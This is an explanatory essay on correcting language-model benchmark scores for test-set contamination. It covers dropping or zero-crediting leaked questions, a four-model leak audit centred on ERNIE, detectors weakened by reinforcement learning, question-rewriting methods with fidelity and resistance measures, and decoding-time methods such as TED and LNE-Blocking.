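The deliberate-leak experiments do not give a figure that an evaluator could subtract from a released model's score, but the simplest salvage method does not need one. The evaluator identifies the leaked questions, then either drops them from the test or counts them all as wrong.

### Dropping leaked questions or marking them wrong

In the example from the beginning, 200 of 1,000 questions had leaked and the model scored 59%. Dropping the leaked questions leaves 400 correct answers out of 800, a score of 50%. Giving them zero credit instead keeps the total at 1,000, so the score is 40%.

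Neither result changes with the difficulty of the leaked questions, but the clean score does:

| Clean accuracy on the leaked questions | Clean score | Score after dropping | Score with zero credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (same as the rest) | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| 85% (easier than the rest) | 57% | 50% | 40% |
| 20% (harder than the rest) | 44% | 50% | 40% |

Dropping leaked questions gives the right answer only in the first row. Reweighting the questions by how likely each was to leak can reduce the bias in the other two rows, but this requires information about the training data.

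Zero credit is too low in every row, by 10 points in the typical case:

*zero-credit score = clean score − leaked share × clean accuracy on the leaked questions*

The zero-credit score equals the clean score only if the model would have got every leaked question wrong without the leak. It might have solved some of them anyway, so the zero-credit score may be too low. If the evaluator has found every leaked question, and the leak neither helped with other questions nor caused any mistakes, the clean score lies between the zero-credit score and the observed one, here from 40% to 59%.

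### Clean subsets

Developers can search their training data for test questions, and some have long reported a second score on only the questions they did not find. Meta did this for Llama 3 in 2024, flagging a question if more than a certain share of its tokens fell within eight-token runs that also appeared in the pretraining data. Meta then subtracted the score on the unflagged questions from the score on the whole benchmark and called the difference the "estimated performance gain" from contamination.

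For the largest model, with 405 billion parameters, Meta flagged 85% of HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, and estimated a gain of 14.3 points. It flagged 52% of Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, but estimated a gain of only 0.8 points. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, it flagged 95% and estimated a gain of 41 points. The model scored 85.9% on the whole benchmark, so it must have scored about 45% on the unflagged 5%. Memorisation may explain some of that difference, but the unflagged questions may also be unusually hard.

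Meta's choice of threshold probably made the gains look larger, because for each benchmark Meta used the value that produced the largest statistically significant gain. It could not give an estimate for MMLU, MMLU-Pro, HumanEval or MBPP, because eight-token overlaps were so common in these benchmarks that even stricter thresholds flagged too much of them.

Dropping questions that match the training text works better when there are few of them. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) describes using matching runs of 13 words to check a method of choosing training data. In nine of twelve tests, fewer than 0.3% of the questions matched, so removing them could hardly change the score. The researchers also removed the overlapping text from the training pool and trained again, which rules out memorisation more directly but is rarely affordable for a large model.

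Scoring each model only on the questions it has not seen also makes models hard to compare, because each one takes a different test. Anthropic avoided this in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, according to *swe bench*, a set of outside notes on the report that accompanied the model. A Claude-based auditor estimated the probability that each solution to a SWE-bench problem was memorised, and Anthropic removed any problem flagged for one model from every model's score. A companion page, *Section 6*, reports that the new model's improvement held up at every threshold for flagging. Anthropic left out another benchmark, MMMU-Pro, because it could not resolve doubts about contamination.

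### An audit of four base models

Outsiders can run a similar check on what a model writes, which is how *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found the leaks in ERNIE and DeepSeek. The November 2026 audit covered four public base models and 20 benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers took these steps:

1. They gave the model a few solved examples followed by one test question.
2. They switched off the signals that normally end a response, so the model kept writing until it reached a limit of between 256 and 4,096 tokens. A base model tends to continue in the same format, with another question and answer.
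3. A program compared the new questions with the rest of the test set, leaving out everything that was already in the prompt. A match had to include the whole question, any answer options or accompanying passage, and the reference answer. The program ignored differences in spacing and capital letters but did not accept paraphrases.
4. The researchers ran each benchmark again in the normal way to get the model's score. They then changed the mark for every leaked question to zero and called the result the Anti-Hack score.

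Besides ERNIE and DeepSeek, they tested Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base. These are some of the leaked shares, with the average scores over all 20 benchmarks:

| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
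| MMLU | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| MATH-500 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Average score** | 77.95 | 79.86 | 80.01 | 85.17 |
| **Average Anti-Hack score** | 76.48 | 78.55 | 75.03 | 68.55 |

ERNIE fell from first place to last. According to 智东西's Chinese news report *280B总参数、14B激活！百度开源文心5.5 Flash Base，拿下同尺寸SOTA* (2026), ERNIE had been ahead of the same three models in several areas in Baidu's own tests.

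Leaks in a base model also affect the work that others build on it. Baidu's release page, *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026), recommends the model as "a clean research baseline" for comparing training methods. "Clean" means that the model has had no training after pretraining. But if a researcher fine-tunes ERNIE and then tests it on GSM8K, the score may change because the model recalls the test better or worse, not because its arithmetic has changed.

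### What ERNIE's fall shows

The matches are strong evidence that ERNIE trained on the test questions, because it is hard to see how else a model could write out whole questions in their original order with the right answers. But the Anti-Hack scores do not show that ERNIE is the weakest of the four models.

On GSM8K, zero credit lowers ERNIE's score from 91.2% to 17.2%. DeepSeek, a model of similar size with almost no detected leak, scores 84%. It is very unlikely that ERNIE could solve only 17% of these problems without having seen them. The published figures also make it possible to work out what dropping the leaked questions would have given:

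| ERNIE's score on | Observed | Zero credit | Dropping | Questions left after dropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 100% | 3.7% | 100% | 6 |
| OpenBookQA | 98.6% | 14.2% | 97.3% | 73 |
| GSM8K | 91.2% | 17.2% | about 86.5% | about 260 |
| GPQA | 59.2% | 32.8% | 50.2% | 293 |

Dropping the leaked questions suggests an inflation of about 5 points on GSM8K and 9 on GPQA. Over all 20 benchmarks, it would give ERNIE an average of about 84, still the highest of the four. The two rules use the same list of leaked questions but put ERNIE at opposite ends of the ranking.

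The scores after dropping leaked questions are probably still too high, because the remaining questions may have leaked as well. A model that reproduces most of a test set in order has presumably trained on the whole file, and the audit misses any question that the model does not reproduce exactly. In one run, ERNIE wrote out 15 further OpenBookQA questions, of which 14 matched completely. For HumanEval, six questions would be too few for a meaningful score even if they were clean.

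The seven of the 20 benchmarks that seem not to have leaked provide better evidence. The audit found less than 1% of their questions in any model's output. ERNIE has the highest average on these seven, 83.9, compared with 82.0 for Hy3, 80.1 for MiMo and 77.6 for DeepSeek. Baidu may have tuned the model for these tests in other ways, or the audit may have missed leaks. Still, ERNIE looks like a strong model with badly inflated scores on several benchmarks.

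The size of the penalty also depends on the matching rule. HumanEval+ has the same 164 questions as HumanEval, with more thorough tests and its own reference solutions. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the questions in HumanEval+, but it reproduced both the question and the reference solution for only 6.1%. Because the rule required both to match, ERNIE kept most of its score on HumanEval+ (84.8% fell to 78.7%) but lost nearly all of its score on HumanEval. If a match on the question alone had been enough, ERNIE's average would have fallen to 60.9, though it ranks last under either rule.

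Some matches are not leaks, because a model that has one of WinoGrande's twin questions in its prompt can write the other without having seen it. Each of the four models matched between 12.6% and 14.4% of WinoGrande. The researchers warn against reading this as leakage, but the Anti-Hack averages still give those questions zero credit. This accounts for about 0.5 points of DeepSeek's 1.5-point loss and a similar part of Hy3's.

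ERNIE's leak can distort a ranking because the other three models mostly did not share it. MiMo shared much of it on HumanEval, but none of the three had a comparable leak on OpenBookQA, GSM8K or GPQA. Xiao and Cheng found that contamination hardly affected the order of 47 older models. But when they added deliberately contaminated models to the comparison, one of these models fell 17 places on GSM8K after the original questions were replaced with reworded ones.

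### Leaks that the detector misses

Both rules need a complete list of the leaked questions. In an appendix to their paper, Chai and colleagues work out what happens when the list comes from an imperfect detector and the evaluator drops whatever it flags:

*filtered score = [(1 − a)(1 − f) × C + a × m × L] ÷ [(1 − a)(1 − f) + a × m]*

Here *a* is the leaked share of the benchmark, *f* is the share of unleaked questions that the detector wrongly flags, and *m* is the share of leaked questions that it misses. *C* is the model's accuracy on unleaked questions and *L* is its accuracy on leaked ones. The score is a weighted average of *C* and *L*, so if *L* is higher than *C*, any missed leak raises the score above *C*.

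Chai and colleagues tested a Min-K% filter on a model they had contaminated with MMLU questions. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the unleaked questions, the filter missed about 14% of the leaked ones. In the example with 200 leaked questions out of 1,000, a filter with those error rates would keep 720 unleaked questions and 28 leaked ones. With accuracies of 50% on unleaked questions and 95% on leaked ones, the filtered score would be 51.7%, close to the clean 50%. The filtered score is less accurate when more questions have leaked. If 800 had leaked, the filter would keep 180 unleaked questions and 112 leaked ones, and the score would be 67.3%.

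The proof assumes that the questions the detector keeps are typical of their group, leaked or unleaked. Real detectors probably violate this assumption in ways that partly offset each other. They are more likely to miss leaked questions that the model has memorised only weakly, which inflate the score less than the formula implies. They are also more likely to flag unleaked questions with predictable wording, and if those are easier than average, the remaining test is too hard. Chai and colleagues acknowledge that discarding questions can bias the score, and use both problems to argue for their own method, which keeps every question and suppresses memorised answers during the test.

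Audits can miss leaks, which also limits what an evaluator can conclude when an audit finds nothing. The four-model audit found no exact matches for MATH-500, but the researchers note that this does not prove the training data was clean. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of how models grade essays, calls checks for memorised text, including its own, weak detectors. Partly for that reason, it gives more weight to its newer set of essays. Similarly, according to *CleanScore* (2026), finding no difference between scores on original and reworded questions puts a limit on score inflation from exact wording, but a much looser one on contamination as a whole.

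### Reasoning models

Detection is even harder for reasoning models, which write out many steps before answering. Developers usually fine-tune a model on worked solutions, then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) leaked half the questions of six benchmarks at different stages of this training and tested ten detectors.

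Qwen2.5-7B averaged 47.2% when its fine-tuning data included the questions, compared with 38.4% after clean fine-tuning. Some detectors could distinguish leaked from unleaked questions. One that uses only the probabilities the model assigns to its own responses did so with an AUC of 0.755. The best, LiRA, reached 0.891, but it requires access to data similar to the training data.

The researchers then applied reinforcement learning with clean problems. The simple detector's AUC fell to 0.613 and LiRA's to 0.801. With more training, the simple detector performed close to chance. Most of the score inflation remained, with the contaminated model scoring 45.6%, against 40.5% for a clean model given the same kind of reinforcement learning.

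Wang and colleagues trace the effect to clipping, a common safeguard that limits how far unusual responses can change the model in one update. With clipping, the model became about as confident on questions it had not seen as on those it had, which removed the difference that detectors look for. Without clipping, the simple detector's AUC fell by only 0.022, instead of 0.142. Extra fine-tuning on clean data did not hide the leak, so additional training alone does not explain the effect.

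A leak at the end of training was even harder to detect. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned finished reasoning models on the leaked questions with worked solutions. One model's average score rose from 48.4% to 60.1%, but LiRA's AUC averaged only 0.587 across the models, and a test for word-for-word recall scored no higher than 0.57 on any of them. The models had also become more confident on unseen questions from the same benchmarks, perhaps because they had learned how to solve that type of problem instead of memorising particular solutions.

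A detector that does no better than guessing flags leaked and unleaked questions at the same rate. Dropping the flagged questions then barely changes the score, and giving them zero credit penalises clean and contaminated models alike. The audit of ERNIE avoided this problem by testing base models, which had not yet undergone reinforcement learning. Many developers never release a base model, so outsiders cannot audit their models this way. Wang and colleagues therefore ask developers to publish more intermediate versions of their models.

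### Audits as a disclosure standard

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls for developers to routinely publish decontamination reports and adjusted scores. This is a better use for such audits than estimating clean scores. An audit requires no new questions, and anyone can repeat it when the weights are public. Its evidence is also easy to check, since a reader can compare the model's output with the test set line by line.

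Marking leaked questions wrong, instead of dropping them, gives developers a reason to filter them out of the training data. If evaluators only drop the questions, a developer loses little by leaving them in. DeepSeek and Hy3 lost under 1.5 points each, so a developer can evidently keep that loss small.

Some developers already report on contamination. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.5 has a section on decontamination. *IronLLM* (2026), which presents a small model for robots and other devices, describes how its developers searched the pretraining data for runs of five words from benchmark questions. They also searched the fine-tuning data for questions with a similar meaning, and counted a match only if it tested the same thing as the benchmark question.

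These developers used different definitions of a leak, so their figures are not comparable. The HumanEval+ result shows how much the definition matters. A useful report would state the matching rule, the number of questions left after dropping the leaked ones, and the scores under both rules. If the two scores are close, as for DeepSeek, the leaks the audit found matter little, but if they are 16 points apart, as for ERNIE, the benchmark average is a poor measure of the model's ability.

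A reporting standard could also reward concealment. A developer who trains on reworded questions, or adds the questions in a final round of fine-tuning, may pass an audit that a more careless competitor fails. Developers could make concealment harder by giving auditors access to earlier versions of the model or to the training data, which auditors can search regardless of what the finished model reproduces.

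## Rewriting leaked questions

An evaluator can rewrite leaked questions instead of dropping them or marking them wrong. A model that has only memorised the original text should then have to work out the answer. Language models usually do the rewriting, which makes it cheap. The methods differ mainly in how much of a question they change.

### Clean-Eval

Clean-Eval, the 2024 method of Zhu and colleagues, changes only the wording:

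1. A GPT-3 model paraphrases each question in several ways. It also translates the question into another language, such as Chinese or German, and back into English, which tends to swap some words for synonyms.
2. The same model judges whether each candidate still means the same as the original. If none does, the original question stays in the test.
3. BLEURT, a program that scores how close two texts are in meaning, compares the remaining candidates with the original. The evaluator keeps the least similar one.

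For example, one exam question asks which definition of evolution would have been "most foreign to Charles Darwin". The new version asks which view he was "least familiar with" and keeps the same four answer options.

To test the method, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on questions from 18 benchmarks and then gave it rewritten versions of the same questions. For comparison, they fine-tuned a second version on other questions from the same benchmarks. The contaminated model averaged 86.0% on the original questions and 66.9% on the rewritten ones, while the comparison model averaged 63.2% on the originals. Rewriting seems to have removed more than four-fifths of the score inflation.

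The results for single benchmarks are much worse:

| Benchmark | Contaminated model, original questions | Contaminated model, rewritten questions | Comparison model, original questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 100% | 78.7% | 74.3% |
| GSM8K | 50.7% | 26.3% | 7.0% |
| C-Eval (Chinese exams) | 87.3% | 85.0% | 30.0% |
| MMLU | 82.7% | 25.0% | 37.3% |
| MRPC (matching sentences) | 96.3% | 60.3% | 79.3% |

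On C-Eval, rewriting removed almost none of the inflation. On MMLU, it lowered the score to 25%, the level expected from guessing among four options. Across all 18 benchmarks, the rewritten score differed from the comparison model's score by an average of 13 points. It was too high on ten benchmarks and too low on eight, so the errors mostly cancelled out in the average score.

### Inference-Time Decontamination

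Clean-Eval rewrites the whole test. *Inference-Time Decontamination* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), by a separate team, proposes rewriting only the questions that seem to have been in the model's training data. The method, ITD, uses the Min-K% detector to flag questions and GPT-4 to rewrite them. For GSM8K, GPT-4 invents a new story but keeps every number and calculation, so a problem about eggs might become one about candies. For MMLU, it substitutes synonyms and leaves names and numbers alone, because someone would have to check any new facts. The detector then checks the new version, and GPT-4 rewrites it again if it is still flagged, up to three times in total.

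The team fine-tuned Llama 2 on half of each benchmark, having chosen the halves so that the model had scored the same on both beforehand:

| | Leaked half, original | Leaked half, flagged questions rewritten | Leaked half, all questions rewritten | Unleaked half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 40.1% | 30.9% | 28.8% | 18.6% |
| MMLU (sample) | 87.5% | 70.9% | 61.3% | 53.6% |

Zhu and colleagues report that ITD lowered accuracy by 22.9% on GSM8K and 19.0% on MMLU, relative to the inflated scores. If accuracy on the unleaked half is the clean score, the inflation was 21.5 points on GSM8K and 33.9 on MMLU. ITD removed 9.2 and 16.6 of those points, a little under half in both cases.

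Part of the shortfall arose because the detector missed 37% of the leaked GSM8K questions and 21% of the leaked MMLU questions, even though the team had set its threshold using questions they knew to be leaked or unleaked. An evaluator of a released model would not have such questions. But even rewriting every question removed only 53% of the inflation on GSM8K and 77% on MMLU, so the model could still use some of what it had memorised.

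The rewriting does not seem to have made the questions harder overall. Before the deliberate leak, Llama 2 scored 12.6% on the original GSM8K questions and 13.3% on the rewritten ones. On MMLU, it scored 45.7% on the originals and 44.0% on the rewrites.

The team also tried ITD on released models. For Mistral-7B, the detector flagged only 0.1% of GSM8K, and the score barely moved, from 41.7% to 41.4%. When the team rewrote every question, the score fell to 39.7%. That 2-point drop is close to the 2.7-point gap between the same model's scores on GSM8K and GSM1k, so the detector may have missed a small leak.

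ITD also makes models harder to compare. It flags different questions for each model, so two models can take different tests. The team reuses stored rewrites to limit this problem.

### LastingBench

*LastingBench* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) changes the facts, not just the wording. It is for tests in which the model answers questions about documents it is given. If a document gives the answer as Dubai, LastingBench might change it to Mars, which becomes the correct answer. A model that answers from memory will still write "Dubai" and get the question wrong.

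The method has three steps:

1. A model, DeepSeek-R1, attempts each question in several forms. The question counts as leaked if the model can answer it without the documents, fails when the question is reworded, or gives the old answer to a version that contradicts the original.
2. DeepSeek-R1 explains how it reaches the answer from the documents. A search program uses that explanation to find the passages with the evidence.
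3. A model writes several contradictory versions of those passages, and a formula selects one:

*score = perplexity of the question alone − perplexity of the question after the new passage*

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model. Fang and colleagues interpret a high score as a strong contradiction of what the model knows. But the perplexity of the question alone is the same for every version, so the formula selects the passage that makes the question most predictable. The score therefore seems to measure relevance more than contradiction.

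LastingBench revised between 61% and 81% of the entries in four benchmarks. Most of the 11 models tested scored lower on the revised versions. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document, DeepSeek-V3 fell from 72% to 42% and GPT-4o from 69% to 45%.

These drops do not measure inflation, because Fang and colleagues had no clean model to show how large the drop should have been. HotpotQA's questions are based on Wikipedia, so a model can know an answer without having seen the benchmark. The changed passages may also be harder to use. In a second version of HotpotQA, Fang and colleagues replaced each answer with a random alternative and adjusted the evidence to match. DeepSeek-V3 scored 50% on that version, 8 points more than on the contradictory one. Remembering the old answer doesn't help on either version, so the gap probably reflects the difficulty of following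 a text that contradicts what the model has learned. Following such a text is a useful skill to test, but HotpotQA was not designed to test it.

Fang and colleagues also fine-tuned four models on one of the benchmarks and found that the rewritten questions were harder to learn than the originals. They expect this to reduce the harm from future leaks, although harder questions can still be memorised with enough repetition.

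*CoreEval* (2025) takes a related approach, adding recent real-world information to existing datasets with little human involvement. This protects against leakage only for models trained before the new information became public.

### Fidelity and resistance

A lower score after rewriting proves little by itself, since turning every question into nonsense would lower the score even more. Comparing the new score with a clean model's score is better, but the two scores can match by chance. Sun and colleagues therefore use two measures that compare results question by question.

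Fidelity is the share of questions on which a clean model gets the same result, right or wrong, before and after rewriting. Resistance is the share of rewritten questions on which the clean and contaminated models get the same result:

*fidelity = 1 − H(clean model on original, clean model on rewritten)*

*resistance = 1 − H(clean model on rewritten, contaminated model on rewritten)*

The normalised Hamming distance, *H*, is the share of questions on which two lists of results differ. An unchanged benchmark has a fidelity of 100% by definition, but its resistance may be poor. Replacing GSM8K with a history quiz would probably give high resistance and low fidelity.

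Here is an example with five questions:

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model, original | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | 40% |
| Contaminated model, original | right | right | right | right | wrong | 80% |
| Clean model, rewritten | wrong | right | wrong | right | wrong | 40% |
| Contaminated model, rewritten | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | right | 40% |

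The rewriting lowers the contaminated model's accuracy from 80% to 40%, the clean model's original score, so it succeeds completely by that measure. But the contaminated model now gets questions 4 and 5 right, while the clean model originally got 1 and 2 right. Rewriting changed the clean model's results on questions 1 and 4, so fidelity is 3/5, or 60%. On the rewritten test, the two models differ on questions 2 and 5, so resistance is also 60%. The matching averages are a coincidence, and another model's score might not match.

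### A test of 20 strategies

Sun and colleagues used these measures to test 20 rewriting strategies on five benchmarks: ARC-Challenge, MMLU, TruthfulQA, GSM8K and RepliQA. RepliQA, released in December 2024, asks about invented people and places, so none of the models could have trained on it.

For the other four benchmarks, the researchers had to find models that were probably clean. They ran three contamination tests on 14 candidates. One was Min-K%, and another checked whether a model found the questions more predictable in their published order than in a shuffled one. The third hid one of the wrong answer options and asked the model to guess its text. Four models failed at least one test, and the researchers kept the other ten, which had between 3 and 34 billion parameters.

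Passing a contamination test does not prove that a model is clean. Sun and colleagues show in an appendix that some models passed only narrowly. A *p*-value below 0.05 on the question-order test counted as a sign of contamination, and Phi-3-medium had exactly 0.050 on MMLU. Phi-3-medium also belongs to a family of models that did better on GSM8K than on GSM1k at almost every size.

The researchers then contaminated each model in two ways. For mild contamination, they mixed three copies of the benchmark with 20,000 general training examples and trained on the mixture once. For intensive contamination, they trained on the benchmark alone three times. The model saw each question three times in both cases. The effects varied widely. Yi-1.5-34B gained 83 points on RepliQA from mild contamination, while Falcon3-10B gained less than 1 point on GSM8K.

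GPT-4o carried out all the rewriting. Sixteen strategies were meant to keep a question's meaning, and four changed it on purpose. These are some of the results after intensive contamination:

| Strategy | MMLU fidelity | MMLU resistance | GSM8K fidelity | GSM8K resistance | RepliQA fidelity | RepliQA resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 100% | 85.2% | 100% | 73.7% | 100% | 59.7% |
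| Adding an irrelevant web address | 94.8% | 86.0% | 88.5% | 73.8% | 99.6% | 59.8% |
| Synonyms | 93.5% | 85.9% | 86.4% | 74.2% | 96.4% | 68.8% |
| Clean-Eval | 88.1% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 75.2% | 96.4% | 73.1% |
| ITD | 83.6% | 87.7% | 81.1% | 77.1% | 96.3% | 72.7% |
| MPA | 68.6% | 88.9% | 79.0% | 76.1% | 95.7% | 80.3% |
| Translation into Chinese | 76.1% | 85.5% | 74.2% | 75.0% | 96.2% | 95.9% |
| Analysis Extension | 66.6% | 96.4% | – | – | – | – |

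MPA adds background to the question, rewords everything, inserts an extra wrong option and shuffles the options. Analysis Extension uses GPT-4o to write a new, more analytical question on the same topic, with a new answer.

None of the 16 meaning-preserving strategies had significantly higher resistance than the unchanged benchmark on all five tests. ITD and MPA did best on most benchmarks, and some of their gains were significant. After intensive contamination, MPA raised resistance on RepliQA from 59.7% to 80.3%, but neither strategy gained more than 6 points on any other benchmark. On the unchanged MMLU, the clean and contaminated models got different results on 14.8% of the questions. MPA reduced that to 11.1%, but it also changed the clean model's result on 31.4% of the questions.

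The four meaning-altering strategies improved resistance over the unchanged benchmark on both tests where the researchers applied them, ARC-Challenge and MMLU. On MMLU after intensive contamination, their resistance was 89% to 97%, but their fidelity was only 66% to 70%. An early version of the paper reported that no strategy significantly improved resistance on all benchmarks. The final version limits that statement to the meaning-preserving strategies.

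Translation into Chinese scored about 96% for both fidelity and resistance on RepliQA, but on the other benchmarks it lowered fidelity to around 75–80% and hardly improved resistance. Fidelity is high on RepliQA because the questions are about invented people, so a clean model gets nearly all of them wrong before and after translation. Yi-1.5-34B's clean score, for example, can't have been above 7.1%, because intensive contamination raised it by 92.9 points.

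### Noise in the two measures

Some of the lost fidelity comes from language models' sensitivity to irrelevant details rather than from flaws in the rewriting. Putting a meaningless web address in front of each question changed the clean models' results on 5% of MMLU questions and 11.5% of GSM8K questions, and shuffling the answer options changed 19% of MMLU results. A fidelity of 90% may therefore be about as good as a rewritten test can get.

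Resistance has a similar problem, because any fine-tuning changes some of a model's answers. The clean models had no extra training, while the contaminated ones were trained on the benchmark and, in the mild version, on 20,000 other examples. On GSM8K, resistance after intensive contamination was between 73% and 77% for every strategy. Much of the remaining difference may come from what the models learned about solving such problems or about the expected answer format, rather than from memorised answers. A comparison model trained on similar but different questions would have helped separate these effects.

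Both measures also reduce each result to right or wrong. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) instead uses each question's solve probability, the chance that one sampled response is correct. Suppose a clean model solves each of two questions half the time. After a correction, the contaminated model solves one 90% of the time and the other 10%. Its average is still 50%, but its solve probability on each question differs from the clean model's by 40 points.

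*Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* measures the gap between the contaminated and clean models on each question before averaging, and groups the questions by how often the clean model solves them. Without the grouping, a method could look good on a test that the clean model nearly always fails by making the contaminated model fail every question. Using this measure, the paper found that comparing average scores had consistently overestimated how well earlier methods restored clean performance, across three model families and two forms of contamination.

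Sun and colleagues suggest measuring resistance by the correlation between two lists of scores when results are not simply right or wrong. But if a leak raised every question's score by the same amount, the correlation would still be perfect, so this measure would not detect the inflation.

### Why light edits fail and heavy edits change the test

One question from ARC-Challenge asks, "Which statement best describes the effect of the Sun on the oceans?" The right option is that the Sun influences the formation of waves. Replacing words with synonyms changes "describes the effect" to "outlines the impact" but leaves all four options as they were, so a model that has memorised the right option only needs to recognise it. Shuffling the options changes only their letters. ITD and MPA also reword the options, which may be one reason they do better.

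A model can also use a remembered answer when the wording changes more. In a second experiment with Clean-Eval, Zhu and colleagues put a GSM8K problem and its answer in the prompt, then asked GPT-3 the same problem. GPT-3 scored 64.3% when the wording was identical, 50.7% when it was rewritten, and 12.3% when the example in the prompt was a different problem. This shows that a model can often match a reworded question to an answer it has already seen, although here the answer was in the prompt rather than leaked into the training data.

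Training experiments have produced similar results. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned models on reworded duplicates of test questions, then tested them on the originals. After the longer of two training runs, Qwen3-8B scored 73.6%, compared with 60.4% after clean training and 99.2% after training on exact copies. The duplicates gave Qwen3-8B about a third of the advantage that exact copies did, and gave Olmo 3 nearly three-quarters. The effect of a leak also persisted after paraphrasing in LeakScale, but not in Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment with MATH.

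Heavier edits make memorised answers less useful because they change the question. Analysis Extension turns the question about the Sun into one about how solar radiation, ocean currents and temperature gradients interact to affect the global climate. It also turns a school chemistry question about the products of an acid-base reaction into a comparison with other neutralisation reactions. A clean model that could answer the original question may well fail the new one.

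Edits can also make the official answer wrong. One TruthfulQA question is at what age you can vote, and the correct answer is that it depends on the country. MPA added a few sentences of background about democracy in the United States and changed the question to the voting age there, but kept the old answer. In another case, GPT-4o turned an MMLU question about whether two actions were morally wrong into one about the definition of moral wrong. A human expert judged the new answer incorrect.

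Faulty questions like these can raise resistance. If the official answer is wrong, a clean model and a contaminated model will usually both fail, which counts as agreement. High resistance is therefore not evidence that the rewritten questions are good.

### Using a rewritten benchmark as a new test

A rewritten test with low fidelity can still be good, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. They interpret low fidelity as a sign that the test has changed enough that people need to check the answers, the difficulty and the skill being tested. A benchmark with 67% fidelity and 96% resistance could be a good new test set, since training on the old questions gives a model little advantage on it.

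But rewriting then loses most of its advantages. The evaluator has to test older models again, as with any new test set. Checking the questions also costs about $40 each at the pace of FLAME's experts and GPQA's hourly rate, though school-level questions would be quicker to check.

The new questions can also leak. The ITD team published more than 4,000 rewritten GSM8K entries and over 2,500 for MMLU, which developers can now train on. A developer could also produce similar rewrites by applying the published method to the original benchmark. Zhu and colleagues concede that ITD has limited effect on a model whose developer has done this. They expect the detection step to identify such models, but in their own experiment it missed over a third of the leaked GSM8K questions, which the model had trained on as exact copies.

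## Suppressing memorised answers while the model is tested

An evaluator can keep the questions unchanged and interfere with the model while it answers, to stop it from reciting what it has memorised. Unlike scores on rewritten questions, the corrected scores still refer to the original test. Researchers have proposed several ways of doing this since 2024, and most rely on how a model turns probabilities into text.

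### Next-token probabilities and greedy decoding

A language model writes its response one token at a time, giving a probability to every possible next token. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the response is the same every time. Sampling picks a token at random according to the probabilities. If the model gives 90% to "The" and 10% to "She" as the first word, greedy decoding always starts with "The", while about 5 of 50 sampled responses start with "She".

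Small differences in probability add up over a long response, so samples usually differ from the greedy response and from one another. Training on a test question raises the probabilities of the tokens in its solution, so sampled responses tend to match the greedy one almost word for word.

### TED

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization or Memorization*, discard the responses that look memorised and score the rest. Their method, TED (Trustworthy Evaluation via output Distribution), has four steps:

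1. The model answers each question once with greedy decoding and 50 times by sampling.
2. A program counts how many tokens it would have to insert, delete or replace to turn each sample into the greedy response. This count is the edit distance. The program discards every sample with a distance of two or less.
3. If several of the remaining samples are identical, it keeps one of them.
4. The score is the share of correct responses among those left.

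Suppose 43 of the 50 samples are correct, but 40 of those are near-copies of the greedy response. Of the other 10, 3 are correct. If those 10 all differ from one another, TED lowers the score for this question from 86% to 30%.

Dong and colleagues tested TED on models they had trained on the test questions up to 20 times. In one set of results, 20 repetitions raised the score from a clean 21.9% to 93.0%. TED lowered it to 30.8%, which removes 87% of the inflation. Discarding near-copies accounted for almost all of the reduction. On its own it lowered the score to 32.0%, while removing duplicates alone lowered it to 83.1%.

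After only seven repetitions, however, the TED score was 36.4%, so the corrected score fell as the leak got worse. When a model recites its memorised answer almost every time, the few samples that survive the filter are unusual, and many may be wrong. In an extreme case reported by Hou and colleagues, Llama 3.1-8B had a clean score of 71.9% on GSM8K, but TED gave it 5.0% after heavy contamination. They had also raised the edit-distance limit from 2 to 50 tokens for this benchmark, so the right setting seems to depend on the task.

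TED can also discard answers that a model worked out rather than memorised. A short program may have only one natural form, so a good programmer would write it the same way each time. Dong and colleagues applied TED to two versions of ChatGPT on HumanEval. The older version's score fell from 61.3% to 55.4% and the newer one's from 72.5% to 59.6%. On 90 recent CodeForces problems, which were probably not in the training data, neither score changed by more than 0.1 points. This fits their conclusion that HumanEval had leaked, but ChatGPT solved under 8% of the CodeForces problems, so TED had few correct answers to discard.

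### LNE-Blocking

Hou and colleagues prevent the model from starting its answer in the most probable way. They decide how strongly to intervene by measuring the model's uncertainty, or entropy, at each token:

*entropy = −(sum of p × ln p over all possible next tokens)*

The entropy is 0 if one token has all the probability, and 0.69 if two tokens have 50% each. LNE, the length-normalised entropy, is the average over the whole response. A low value suggests memorisation. The method works as follows:

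1. The model answers the question with greedy decoding, and a program calculates the LNE.
2. The program sets the number of tokens to block:

   *blocked tokens = T × (1 − LNE ÷ 2), rounded to a whole number*

*T* is the maximum for the task, which Hou and colleagues set to 4 for HumanEval and 7 for GSM8K.
3. The model answers again. At each position up to the number from step 2, the program removes the most probable token, so the model has to use the second most probable. It chooses the rest of the response greedily, as usual.

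If the LNE is 0.5 on a HumanEval task, the program blocks the top token at the first three positions (4 × 0.75).

In one example, a contaminated model's answer was a single line of code beginning with "return". When that word was blocked, the model wrote a loop that did the same job. Another task was to find how deeply parentheses were nested. The memorised program was correct, but after blocking, the model wrote one that only counted the opening parentheses. Hou and colleagues take this failure as a sign of the model's real ability. It may also be a side effect of the blocking, since a clean model could fail too if it couldn't use a good way to begin its answer.

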